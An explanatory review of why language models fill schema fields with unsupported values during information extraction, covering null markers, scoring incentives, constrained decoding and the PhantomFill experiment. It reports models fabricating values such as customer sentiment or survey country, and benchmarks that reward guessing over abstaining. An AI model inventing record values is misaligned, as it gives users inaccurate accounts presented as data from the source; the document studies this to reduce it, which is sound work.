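# Unsupported values in language-model information extraction: why models fill gaps, and how well explicit-only rules, null markers and later checks prevent it

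## What extraction asks for and when a value counts as unsupported

Information extraction is the task of turning a document written for people into a record with fields fixed in advance. Manufacturers extract data from warranty claims, hospitals from discharge summaries, and researchers from published papers. Most such tasks used to need hand-written rules or a program trained for that one purpose. A large language model, a program trained on large collections of text to process and generate language, can instead work from a plain-English description of the fields. Ecologists are among those adopting this method, as *A Scalable Workflow for Extracting Species Interactions From Ecological Literature* describes.

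*What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI* (Megahed, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares an extraction system to a measuring instrument. The system takes a document, a short instruction (the prompt), a schema and sometimes a few worked examples, and returns one record. The schema is the formal list of fields, with their types and permitted values, and serves much the same role as the coding sheet in a manual study. Results can be very good. Four reviewers checked data that two small models had extracted from 30 vehicle recall notices, and in 98.6% of 720 field ratings they judged the field fully correct.

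Problems arise when the document lacks a value that the schema includes. Megahed and colleagues give the example of a maintenance report that records that a motor overheated but not why. The right entry for "root cause" is "unknown", but a model may enter "cooling system failure". That value is plausible, and the finished record will have all the right fields in the right format, so checking its form won't reveal the mistake.

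### Six fields from one field note

Suppose a bumblebee survey contains this note:

> Two B. terrestris queens caught at site 4 in May; PCR positive for N. bombi; mass not recorded

*B. terrestris* is a common bumblebee, *N. bombi* is a microscopic parasite of bumblebees, and PCR is a laboratory test that detects the parasite's DNA. A researcher wants a record with six fields.

| Field | Possible entry | Relation to the note |
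|---|---|---|
| Species | B. terrestris, or Bombus terrestris | Copied, or normalised |
| Pathogen | N. bombi, Nosema bombi, or Vairimorpha bombi | Copied, normalised, or renamed |
| Family | Apidae | True, but absent from the note |
| Country | United Kingdom | A guess |
| Year | 2024 | A guess; the note gives only the month |
| Body mass | null | A stated absence |

Copying "B. terrestris" from the note takes no outside knowledge. Expanding it to "Bombus terrestris" is normalisation, which means rewriting a stated value in a standard form. The entry still names the same animal, even though the word "Bombus" doesn't appear in the note. *CLADE* (2026), a study of how models answer from incomplete pages, likewise counts a page as naming a species if it contains the full Latin name, the abbreviated form or a common name. It puts pages with only the genus or family in a separate category.

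Models can normalise values without being asked to. In *Large Language Models Can Extract Metadata for Annotation of Human Neuroimaging Publications*, Turner, Appaji and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o extract scanner settings from brain-imaging papers. They asked for only one conversion, of scan times into seconds. Where papers gave the size of a three-dimensional image element as "1 mm³ isotropic", meaning equal in all directions, the model also split this into three values of 1 mm. This accounted for 16 of its 35 disagreements with the human reference record. The researchers considered the model's reading correct but acknowledged that a project with other goals might count it as an error.

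The pathogen is a harder case because its name has changed. "N. bombi" abbreviates *Nosema bombi*, but *A formal redefinition of the genera Nosema and Vairimorpha* (Tokarev and colleagues, 2020) redrew that genus and its neighbour *Vairimorpha* on genetic grounds. Recent work tends to use the new name. The review *The Role of Pathogens in Bumblebee Decline* calls the parasite *Vairimorpha bombi*, "formerly classified as *Nosema bombi*", and the new name also appears in the genome paper *Revealing the genome of the microsporidian Vairimorpha bombi*. The change is still disputed. *The recent revision of the genera Nosema and Vairimorpha* (Bartolomé, Higes and colleagues, 2024) called the revision flawed and would fold *Vairimorpha* back into *Nosema*. *Nosema or Vairimorpha* (Bojko, Becnel and colleagues, 2025) compared 508 genes and placed two related honey-bee parasites firmly in *Vairimorpha*.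 GBIF's database entry, *Nosema bombi Fantham & A.Porter, 1914*, keeps the old name.

So a model that expands "N. bombi" to "Vairimorpha bombi" identifies the right organism but gives a name that the note's author did not use. It has moved from normalisation to entity linking, which means matching a name in the text to an entry in a reference database or vocabulary. The "correct" result then depends on which database the researcher picked. The updated name helps someone merging surveys from different decades, but someone checking the record against the note would want the original wording kept beside it.

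Unlike the genus, the family does not appear in the note in any form. Apidae is correct, since a paper title that GBIF cites includes the words "Bombus terrestris (Hymenoptera: Apidae)", but filling it in adds a value the note does not give. Expanding the genus only changes the form of a value that is already there. The distinction can't depend on outside knowledge, because both steps use it. Some cases are less clear. If the schema had a field for sex, most readers would accept "female" as part of what the note means, because it follows from the word "queens".

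"United Kingdom" is an over-inference, meaning a value reached by reasoning from general knowledge or weak hints. "Site 4" identifies a place only for someone who has the survey's list of sites, and this bee lives in many countries. The year is a similar over-inference. A report cover dated 2024 would make 2024 a better guess, but field surveys are often published a year or more after the fieldwork.

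Body mass, country and year all lack a value to extract, but the author has written that nobody recorded the mass, so entering a mass would conflict with the note, whereas entering a country would go beyond it. Clinical projects often need to make a related distinction between a negative finding and one that is not mentioned. The prompt in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026), a study of hospital discharge summaries, allows "yes", "no" and "not_documented" for each clinical feature. "Patient denies alcohol use" justifies a "no" for substance use, while a summary that never mentions the subject gets "not_documented". *5W1H+Which* (2026) divides blanks more finely, by whether the source omits the information, the field does not apply, nobody has extracted the value yet, or permissions hide it.

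### Required fields, nullable fields and enums

Most current systems return records in JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values. A JSON schema sets out which records are valid. Part of one for the bumblebee survey might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "species": {"type": "string"},
    "country": {"enum": ["France", "Ireland", "United Kingdom"]},
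    "body_mass_g": {"type": ["number", "null"]}
  },
  "required": ["species", "country", "body_mass_g"]
}
```

All three fields are required, so each must appear in the output. Body mass is also nullable, meaning it may hold null, JSON's marker for an empty value. Country is an enum, a field restricted to a fixed list of values. For the note above, this schema allows an accurate entry for body mass but not for country, because every valid record must contain a country and the note gives no basis for choosing one.

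A designer can fix the field by adding a null marker, the agreed sign that a value is absent. Common choices are null, "not reported" and "insufficient evidence". *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) gives the example of a support ticket whose schema requires the customer's sentiment, although the call was never transcribed. If the field accepts only a list of sentiments with no "insufficient evidence" option, none of the choices is truthful. A free-text field at least allows "no quote available".

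Required and nullable are separate settings, though people often confuse them. An optional field (one left out of the required list) may be missing from the record altogether. Documentation from dottxt, a company that makes software for structured output, gives the example of a contact record. A missing nickname can mean that nobody asked for one, while a middle name set to null means that the model looked and found none. Treating the two alike makes it impossible to tell later whether anyone checked. Turner and colleagues found that at most settings GPT-4o tended to drop fields that a paper did not report, which broke their processing. It returned every field, with null in the empty ones, only after they removed the randomness from its output.

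### Three kinds of error, and two tests

A record can match the schema's format and still be wrong in several ways. An unsupported value is one that the source text neither states nor entails, whether or not it is true. An omission is a field left empty although the source contains the value, as when a model leaves "pathogen" blank because it does not recognise "N. bombi". A wrong value is an incorrect entry in a field whose correct value is in the source, such as *Bombus lapidarius* for "B. terrestris".

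Strictly, a wrong value is also unsupported, but *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), a test set for extraction from PDF documents, separates wrong values from invented ones by comparing the model's record with a reference record made by human annotators. It counts a hallucination when the reference is null and the model supplies a value, an omission when the reference has a value and the model's record lacks the field, and an accuracy error when both have values that do not match. The distinction matters in practice because an invented value can put false information into whatever system uses the record, while an omission loses true information.

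Wrong values can also be copied word for word from the document. In two of the papers that Turner and colleagues checked, GPT-4o took image dimensions from the description of a different scan. A value therefore counts as supported only if the document supports it for the field being filled, and finding the same characters elsewhere in the text is not enough.

A supported value can still be false. Another of the imaging papers gave an angle of 7 degrees, typeset with a raised zero in place of the degree sign. Conversion to plain text turned this into "70", and the model entered 70, which is false but fully supported by the text it received. A value can also be true but unsupported, like the bumblebee's family. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) has a starker example, in which the supplied text gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding and the model answers 1998, which is factually correct but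 unfaithful to the text.

A checker can test whether a value is supported using only the source document and the record, but testing whether it is true means checking it against the world or a trusted account of it. A reviewer who confirms "Apidae" in an encyclopedia has tested whether the value is true, but has learned nothing about whether the document supports it.

### What earlier research meant by hallucination

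Much of the research on this problem uses the word "hallucination", whose meaning has changed over time. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to work on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Research on summarisation then introduced the distinction that many later papers adopted.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) studied one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. Trained annotators checked 2,500 summaries, five for each of 500 articles, with four written by programs and one by the journalist. They marked any text that the article did not support as a hallucination, either intrinsic (misusing material from the article) or extrinsic (adding material from elsewhere). They did not count paraphrases or anything a reader could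 infer from the article. More than 70% of the summaries contained a hallucination, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were false. These figures describe programs from 2020 or earlier and do not indicate the error rates of current models.

A minority of the additions were true, and whether to allow true additions is a question for extraction too. One article covered a London mayoral election without giving the year, and both a program and the human journalist correctly added "2016". Maynez and colleagues found no consensus on whether to tolerate such additions, but they thought a summary may include them if they are factual. That is defensible for a news summary, where background helps the reader, but much less so for a database column that others will treat as data from the document.

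*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gave the two terms their standard definitions. Intrinsic output contradicts the source, and extrinsic output can be neither supported nor contradicted by it. Under these definitions, "Apidae" is an extrinsic hallucination, even though it is true. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) later defined "extrinsic" relative to the model's training data and classed anything the input does not support as "intrinsic", which makes "Apidae" intrinsic. Under the definition that Liu and colleagues propose, "Apidae" may not be a hallucination at all, because they count only claims that are false in a chosen "reference world". If that world is the note alone, the family is unknown.

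Studies that count errors differ just as much. Imagine that a model returns *Bombus terrestris*, *Nosema bombi*, Apidae, United Kingdom, 2024 and 0.8 g.

- Usman counts any concrete value as a fabrication when the input holds no answer, which gives four.
- Ferguson and colleagues would also reach four, provided that the reference record has null in those fields.
- *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reserves the term for claims that contradict the source documents. That gives one at most, the mass. In its own audit of 606 flagged claims, 284 met this standard, and 50 that were correct by an outside source went into a class of their own.
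- Turner and colleagues call an output a hallucination only if it does not exist in the context of the task, such as a diagnosis missing from the permitted vocabulary. Every entry here is a real family, a real country or an ordinary number, so the count is zero.

The spread is just as wide in real data. *Padding to k* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis of GPT-4's errors on four extraction tasks. Passages that the human annotators had not marked made up between 11.7% and 48.5% of the errors, while passages absent from the input made up between 0% and 4.3%. Counting the first group as hallucinations therefore makes the problem look much more serious than counting only the second.

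Reviews of the literature suggest that researchers will not agree on a definition of hallucination soon. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a survey of definitions across fourteen bibliographic databases that found no consistent usage, and *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports that the share of papers defining the term at all has fallen steadily since 2021. Liu and colleagues ask what a claim to have reduced hallucinations by 40% measures. Unless a paper states its rule for counting hallucinations, that question cannot be answered, and the paper's rates cannot be compared directly with those from other papers.

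### Why users draw the line in different places

Some of the disagreement is legitimate, because people extract data for different purposes. An auditor who must trace each entry to a sentence in the source wants copied values, perhaps with light normalisation. The usual way to get these is an explicit-only rule, an instruction to record only what the source states and infer nothing else. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a study of business relationships between companies, uses such a rule. Its prompt bars outside knowledge and forbids the model to infer a relationship merely because two companies appear together, or to invent one to avoid an empty result.

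Medical coding and phenotyping (working out from records which patients have a given condition) often need more than what a record states explicitly. A discharge summary may list insulin and repeated high blood sugar readings without containing the word "diabetes", and a researcher looking for diabetic patients would want to find that summary. *Clinical text classification with rule-based features and knowledge-guided convolutional neural networks* describes a 2008 research competition on obesity and 15 related diseases that had two tasks. The "textual" task required explicit evidence and had an "Unmentioned" label for diseases that a summary did not address. The "intuitive" task covered cases without an explicit mention, so the organisers removed the "Unmentioned" label. *Keyword-optimized template insertion for clinical note classification via prompt-based learning* describes the intuitive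 labels as medical experts' reading of the same summaries. A model that inferred diabetes from the insulin could therefore be wrong on the textual task but right on the intuitive one.

Some users want the taxonomic family as well. *Overlooked sources of inspiration in biomimetic research*, a study of which organisms engineers imitate, used GPT-4o to process 74,359 entries from the literature. With a first prompt, GPT-4o identified the organism that each project imitated, and with a second it assigned the organism's kingdom, family and other ranks. The researchers split the work because it improved accuracy. The split also separates the organism named in the source from the classification added by the model, so a reader who distrusts the classification can still use the organism's name.

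## Why models fill gaps: scoring incentives, prior knowledge and constrained decoding

Researchers have several explanations for why a model often fills in a field when the document lacks the value. Training and testing may reward guesses. The model may use knowledge from training in place of the missing text. It may fail to detect that the value is missing, or the software that enforces the schema may not allow a blank. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same field, and they call for different remedies.

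### Why a guess beats a blank

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students sitting an exam in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or a blank earns nothing, a student who is unsure should always guess. They prove that guessing is the best strategy on any test scored this way, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer, because at least one possible answer has some chance of earning the point that a blank would forgo.

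A penalty for mistakes changes the result. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one costs c and a blank earns 0. If p is the model's confidence, meaning the probability that its answer is correct, the expected score for answering is

p − c(1 − p)

This is above zero when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With c = 0 the threshold is 0, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right is worth making. With c = 3 the threshold is 0.75. An answer that is 60% likely to be right then has an expected score of 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, and the blank is better. (The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

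Exam questions normally have answers, so a blank in an exam is never correct. In extraction it often is. Let q be the probability that the document lacks the value, and let a correct blank earn a points. A blank now has an expected score of aq, and filling the field pays only when

p > (c + aq)/(1 + c)

Imagine a badly scanned bumblebee report. Judging from the legible parts, there is a 60% chance that it never gives the survey year, a 30% chance that it gives 2024 and a 10% chance that it gives some other year. The best entry depends on the scoring:

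| A wrong value costs | A correct blank earns | Threshold for filling the field | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2024 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 | blank |
| 0 | 1 | 0.60 | blank |
| 3 | 1 | 0.90 | blank |

Rewarding correct blanks is therefore enough to change the best entry here, even without a penalty for wrong values. If the penalty of 3 is added to this reward, no value is worth entering once the chance of a true absence reaches 20%. At that point, the best candidate can be at most 80% likely, and the threshold is also 80%. A penalty for omissions would lower the threshold again.

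Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use a simpler reward that gives the same amount t for every blank. Guessing scores higher on average than leaving a blank when p is greater than t, so a reward of 0.75 sets the same threshold as a penalty of 3. That suits general-knowledge questions, but in extraction it would reward omissions as well as correct blanks.

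### Evidence that incentives matter

Most well-known benchmarks reward guessing. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025 marked each answer right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit for "I don't know", though perhaps less than for a fair answer that contained invented facts.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* illustrates how scoring affects rankings. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the company's gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the time, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini declined only 1% of the time, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. On accuracy alone, the older model scores two points higher. Subtracting a point for each wrong answer gives the newer model −4 per 100 questions and the older one −51. When Kalai and colleagues ran the test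 again for their 2026 paper, the figures differed but the order was the same. They also told both models to answer every question, and the newer one then scored slightly higher, with 21.8% against 20.2%. Its lower accuracy in the ordinary test therefore came from declining to answer rather than from knowing less.

The same paper shows how ranking systems by accuracy can count against a useful safeguard. The researchers had a model answer each question twice and kept the answer only if the two versions agreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this cut correct answers from 71% to 61%. But with a one-point penalty for each error, the score rose from 0.43 to 0.52, which implies that wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%.

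None of this proves that the scoring caused the guessing. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) provides better evidence because it varied the training reward. The researchers trained copies of a small model on logic puzzles using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the scores its answers receive. Each copy earned 1 for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and lost a fixed penalty for an error, with the penalty varying between copies. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the models abstained far more often on hard puzzles than on easy ones. With a penalty of 20, the model stopped answering altogether.

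The researchers then trained a larger model on competition mathematics, where the trade-off was less favourable. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of problems, which implies that correct answers fell from about 88% to about 63%. These experiments show that the reward can create or remove guessing, but not how much of the guessing in commercial models it causes. They also did not involve extracting records from documents.

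Stating the penalty in the prompt without retraining the model has had much weaker effects. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models that they would lose up to 100 points for an error. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and still got more than 10% of answers wrong. The four leading models in the 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues did abstain more as the stated threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 they all scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. One study used mathematics and multiple-choice science questions and the other used obscure facts, which may partly explain the difference. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also tested models without retraining them and found that they abstained at nearly the same rate as the stated penalty changed.

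The most detailed test, Moon's *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), is directly relevant to null markers. It studied 12 versions of small open models, taken from different stages of training. With a stated threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line to the prompt that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Moon also gave the models the exact probability that an answer was correct, so that they only had to compare two numbers. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

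So naming a null marker in a prompt may greatly increase the number of blanks without improving the choice of which fields to leave blank. Moon's models got between 35% and 61% right when they had to answer everything, so a 91% abstention rate must have discarded many correct answers. Moon also cites a 2026 study, I-CALM, in which selective answering depended far more on the reward for abstaining than on the penalty for errors.

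### Knowledge from training

Incentives can explain why a model guesses, but the content of the guess, such as "cooling system failure" or "United Kingdom", comes from patterns in the training text. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word across a large collection of documents. Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that this stage produces errors even if every document is accurate.

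Their argument relates generating statements to the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid. Half the statements in that task are true ones from the training text, and half are random errors. A language model can act as the judge if every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability counts as valid. They prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the training text. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is small, and the usual training method also keeps δ small. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones must therefore generate many false ones. For facts that follow no pattern, the error rate should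 be at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of them wrong. This estimate applies to models after the first stage of training, and later stages can reduce the errors.

By this argument, an unsupported value in extraction should often be true if the fact is common knowledge and usually false if it is specific to the document. Many texts mention that bumblebees belong to the family Apidae, but the mass of a queen at site 4 may appear in none. The theorem covers whether a value is true, not whether the document supports it, so it does not predict whether a model will follow a document that contradicts a familiar fact.

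Expanding abbreviations is a clear example of a model completing a pattern. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three were wrong. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude described a "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", whose initials do not match. A schema with a field for the long form of every abbreviation encourages the same kind of answer whenever a paper does not spell one out.

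Something similar can happen when the model is given a document. In the Google example from *The Map of Misbelief*, the model gave a founding year it remembered instead of the one in the text. In Usman's example of the untranscribed support call, the ticket recorded a high priority and three earlier contacts, and GPT-5.5 reported that the customer was "frustrated". That is a reasonable expectation about such tickets in general, but this ticket contains no evidence about the customer's mood.

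Both cases fit the explanation, but neither measures how often prior knowledge is responsible. In the ticket case, the model may have relied as much on hints in the metadata as on anything it learned in training. A more direct test would replace a familiar value with an unusual one in some copies of each document, delete it in others, and count how often the model still returns the familiar value. If prior knowledge is the main cause, errors should cluster on the values most common in training text.

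### Noticing what is missing

A model may also fill a gap because it has not noticed that anything is missing. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested in isolation whether models can detect missing content. In each of its 4,302 tasks, a model received an original document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines or numbers removed. It had to list what was missing, which a short program could do in every case. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed changes to software.

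The researchers scored 14 models with F1, which combines the share of missing items a model found with the share of its listed items that were really missing. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2%, while GPT-4.1 averaged 49.3% and the older Mixtral 8x7B 14.7%. No model scored above 40% on the software changes. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to how well current models would do.

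The opposite task was much easier. When the researchers added stray lines instead of removing lines, three of the models scored nearly 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the software changes, so comparing two documents was not the main difficulty. Fu and colleagues suggest that models miss deletions because of how attention works. Attention is the mechanism by which these models draw on relevant parts of the text they have received, and a deleted line leaves nothing to attend to.

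To test this idea, they put a visible placeholder wherever they had removed something. It was either a row of ten underlines or the words "missing line" in angle brackets. Average F1 scores rose for all three models they tried:

| Model | No placeholder | Underlines | "Missing line" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 81.3% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5% | 46.5% | 52.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2% | 54.5% | 62.1% |

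The large improvement does not establish that attention is the cause. A placeholder also shows where to look, which would make the task easier for almost any reader. The researchers present their explanation as a hypothesis, and they did not calculate error bars. The prompt's wording and layout also mattered. In a variant of the poetry task, moving the instructions from before the documents to after them lowered Claude's score from 78.8% to 66.1%.

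Extraction differs from this task because the model has no complete original to compare against. Only the schema indicates what the document might have contained, and the missing item is usually a piece of information rather than a particular line of text. If the placeholder result carries over to extraction, models should handle a stated absence better than silence. In the bumblebee note, the model can attend to the words "mass not recorded", but no text marks the country as missing. Similarly, a model should be less likely to invent a country when a printed form has an empty box labelled "Country" than when a paragraph never mentions one. AbsenceBench did not test either prediction.

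### How constrained decoding removes the blank

Incentives, prior knowledge and attention can all affect how likely a model is to produce null. Constrained decoding acts at a later point, on the probabilities that the model has already calculated. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and constrained decoding blocks every token that would break the schema. Each step works as follows:

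1. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary.
2. The software works out which tokens the schema allows next, given what the record contains so far.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, which programmers call masking.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to one again. This is renormalisation.
5. It picks a token, adds it to the record and repeats the process.

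The second step used to be slow, because the software had to check every token in the vocabulary each time, and even GPT-2, a small model, has 50,257. Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, did most of this work in advance by turning the required format into a finite-state machine, a set of states with rules for moving between them, and listing the legal tokens for each state. Their example uses a format for decimal numbers and a vocabulary of five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". The software blocks "A" at the start, because no number contains a letter. After ".2" it allows only "42" and "1", because a number cannot have a second decimal point. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) defines legal tokens in much the same way, as those that still allow the output to end in a valid form.

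Constrained decoding guarantees only the format of the output. In one of Willard and Louf's examples, they asked a version of GPT-2 when Noam Chomsky was born. Without constraints, it generated text saying he was born "in about 1895", near Paris. When they allowed only a four-digit year beginning with 19, it produced "1952". Chomsky was born in 1928, so both answers are wrong, but the second would pass a check on the date's format.

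Suppose a required sentiment field accepts only "mixed", "positive" and "negative", each option is a single token, and the document contains no evidence of sentiment.

| Option | Model's probability | After masking and renormalising |
|---|---|---|
| null | 0.70 | 0 |
| mixed | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| positive | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| negative | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The probabilities of the three legal options add up to 0.30, so the software divides each of them by 0.30. "Mixed" is still three times as likely as "negative", but its probability has risen from 15% to 50%. If the software always picks the most probable token, it will enter "mixed" every time. The finished record won't show that the model originally gave a 70% probability to null, which would have left the field empty.

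When values span several tokens, constrained decoding can favour a value to which the model gave a low probability. In the earlier schema, the country must be France, Ireland or the United Kingdom. Suppose the model gives "United States" a probability of 59%, "France" 40% and "United Kingdom" 1%. "United" is a legal first token because it could lead to "United Kingdom", so it keeps the combined 60% of the two countries that start with it. Once the software has picked "United", only "Kingdom" can legally follow. The record therefore contains "United Kingdom" 60% of the time, although the model gave that country a 1% chance. If the software had compared complete legal values instead, France would have had about a 98% chance, because it has 40 of the 41 percentage points given to legal values.

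In the sentiment example, allowing null solves most of the problem. Null keeps its 70% probability, so software that always picks the most probable token will choose it. Software that samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities will still enter a sentiment 30% of the time.

If the model gives null a probability of only 2%, however, allowing null in the schema changes almost nothing, because the schema cannot make the model favour it. Usman found that five open models left an "insufficient evidence" or null option unused on the fields that mattered most, even though the decoder allowed it. Moon's results suggest that mentioning the option in the prompt can raise its probability a great deal, at least for short factual questions. Anyone who runs a model on their own computer can check the probability of null before redesigning a schema, because the software has to calculate it before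 applying the mask.

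## Experiments that vary only the output format

The sentiment example above assumed that a model favours null until the schema removes that option. Researchers can test this on real models by giving a model the same document and question several times and changing only the answer format. Usman did this in PhantomFill (July 2026), asking thirteen models questions that could not be answered from their inputs.

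### How PhantomFill works

Forty of the inputs are social-media posts on subjects such as health claims, urban policy and parenting. Each comes with engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply. The model has to describe how people reacted. Another twenty are support tickets like the one described earlier, with details about each call but no transcript. The model has to report the customer's sentiment, the main complaints and a representative quote.

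The models answered in three formats:

- Free text of two to four sentences, in which a model can simply say that the information is missing.
- A JSON schema with null markers. Enums accept "insufficient_evidence", while text fields and lists accept null.
- A JSON schema of required fields without null markers. It has a sentiment enum, a list with a minimum number of entries and a quote.

In the main experiment, the schema was only an instruction in the prompt and no software enforced it, so a model could still reply in prose.

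A short program scores the JSON, counting a fabrication whenever a record gives a concrete value for something that can't be determined from the input. This takes no judgement, because Usman built the inputs so that every such value is unsupported. The Coerced Fabrication Rate is the share of outputs that contain a fabrication when fields are required. The Escape Utilization Rate is 1 minus the fabrication rate when null markers are available. A model that refuses in prose also raises this rate without using a null marker, so the name is slightly misleading.

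Another language model had to judge the free-text answers. A second judge agreed with the first 93% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.61. The free-text figures are therefore less certain than the JSON ones.

Usman also prepared posts with three replies that all took the same side, and tickets that included the transcript. A model that leaves fields blank regardless of the evidence would fail on these. The ticket results cover only the four commercial models, all of which filled every required field correctly in 20 out of 20 trials when the transcript was included.

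### Results for the thirteen models

The table shows the percentage of trials on the social-media posts that contained a fabrication. The last column gives the change from free text to required fields, in percentage points. Each figure comes from 40 trials, except that Opus had 53 in each JSON format. The first nine models have open weights, so anyone can download and run them, and the number in most of their names is their size in billions of parameters.

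| Model | Free text | Null markers | Required fields | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 | +2 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 | +35 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 | +18 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 | +5 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 | +8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 | +12 |
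| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 | −55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 | −8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 | +13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 | +98 |

GPT-5.5 shows the clearest effect. It fabricated in 1 of 40 free-text trials, in none with null markers, and in every trial with required fields. On the tickets, the rates for the same three formats were 0%, 0% and 100%, over 20 trials each.

Ten of the thirteen models fabricated in 100% of trials under required fields, but the format had less effect than that figure suggests. The nine open models already fabricated in 91% of free-text trials on average, so the schema could raise their rate very little. Only GPT-5.5 went from almost never fabricating to always fabricating. The next largest increase was for Gemma 4 e4B, from 65% to 100%. The experiment shows that a required schema can cause fabrication in a model that otherwise rarely fabricates,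 but the bigger problem for most of the models tested was that they invented reactions in any format.

The null markers did little to reduce fabrication in the open models, which still fabricated in 60% to 100% of trials. Usman concludes that all nine ignore the option. That conclusion is too strong for Gemma 4 26B, which fabricated in 60% of trials with null markers, 88% in free text and 100% with required fields.

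PhantomFill did not test optional fields. The dottxt documentation page *optional fields* recommends them for information the source may lack and warns that requiring every field forces models to invent values, but it provides no measurements.

### Refusals and what they cost

The three Claude models behaved very differently. When fields were required, Haiku refused in all 40 trials and explained in prose why it could not fill them in honestly. Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials and fabricated in 13%. Sonnet fabricated in 90%, with or without null markers. Haiku is the smallest of the three, so size does not explain the order. Usman attributes the differences to training.

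Haiku's results also show that null markers don't always help. It fabricated in 58% of trials when the schema had null markers and in none when it didn't. Haiku stopped when it couldn't fill the schema without inventing content, but the more reasonable schema with null markers led it to answer, often with invented content.

On the tickets, none of the Claude models fabricated in any format. Sonnet refused the required schema in all 20 trials, although it had invented the reactions to most of the posts. Usman suggests that safety training may lead models to treat inventing a customer's words as more harmful than describing a crowd. The ticket schema also demanded a quote, which may have made the missing evidence more obvious. The experiment did not separate these explanations, but it does show that a model's fabrication rate on one kind of document poorly predicts its rate on another.

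Refusing is honest, but a program that expects JSON cannot read an explanation in prose. The record fails, and someone has to tell this failure apart from an ordinary fault. Usman calls this the "refusal tax". On the tickets, Opus partly solved the problem by returning a JSON object of its own design, with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. Software can read and log such an object, but a program that checks records against the original schema will still reject it. On the posts, only GPT-5.5 with null markers avoided both fabrications and broken formats.

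### Enums and quotations

GPT-5.5's 100% fabrication rate on the tickets counts every record with at least one invented value. The model filled the sentiment enum in all 20 trials, but it invented complaints in only 3 and never invented a quote, writing "no quote available" instead. It therefore fabricated 23 of 60 field values, or 38%.

Usman's explanation is that a text field has room for a disclaimer and an enum does not. This is plausible, and it suggests an easy precaution, checking every schema for required enums that have no null marker. But the fields also differ in how much the ticket hints at their content. Three earlier contacts and a high priority are weak evidence of frustration, while nothing in the ticket suggests what the customer's words were. GPT-5.5 may have filled the sentiment field partly because the ticket contained some evidence for it. Asking for sentiment in a text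 field, and for something the ticket doesn't hint at in an enum, would separate the two explanations.

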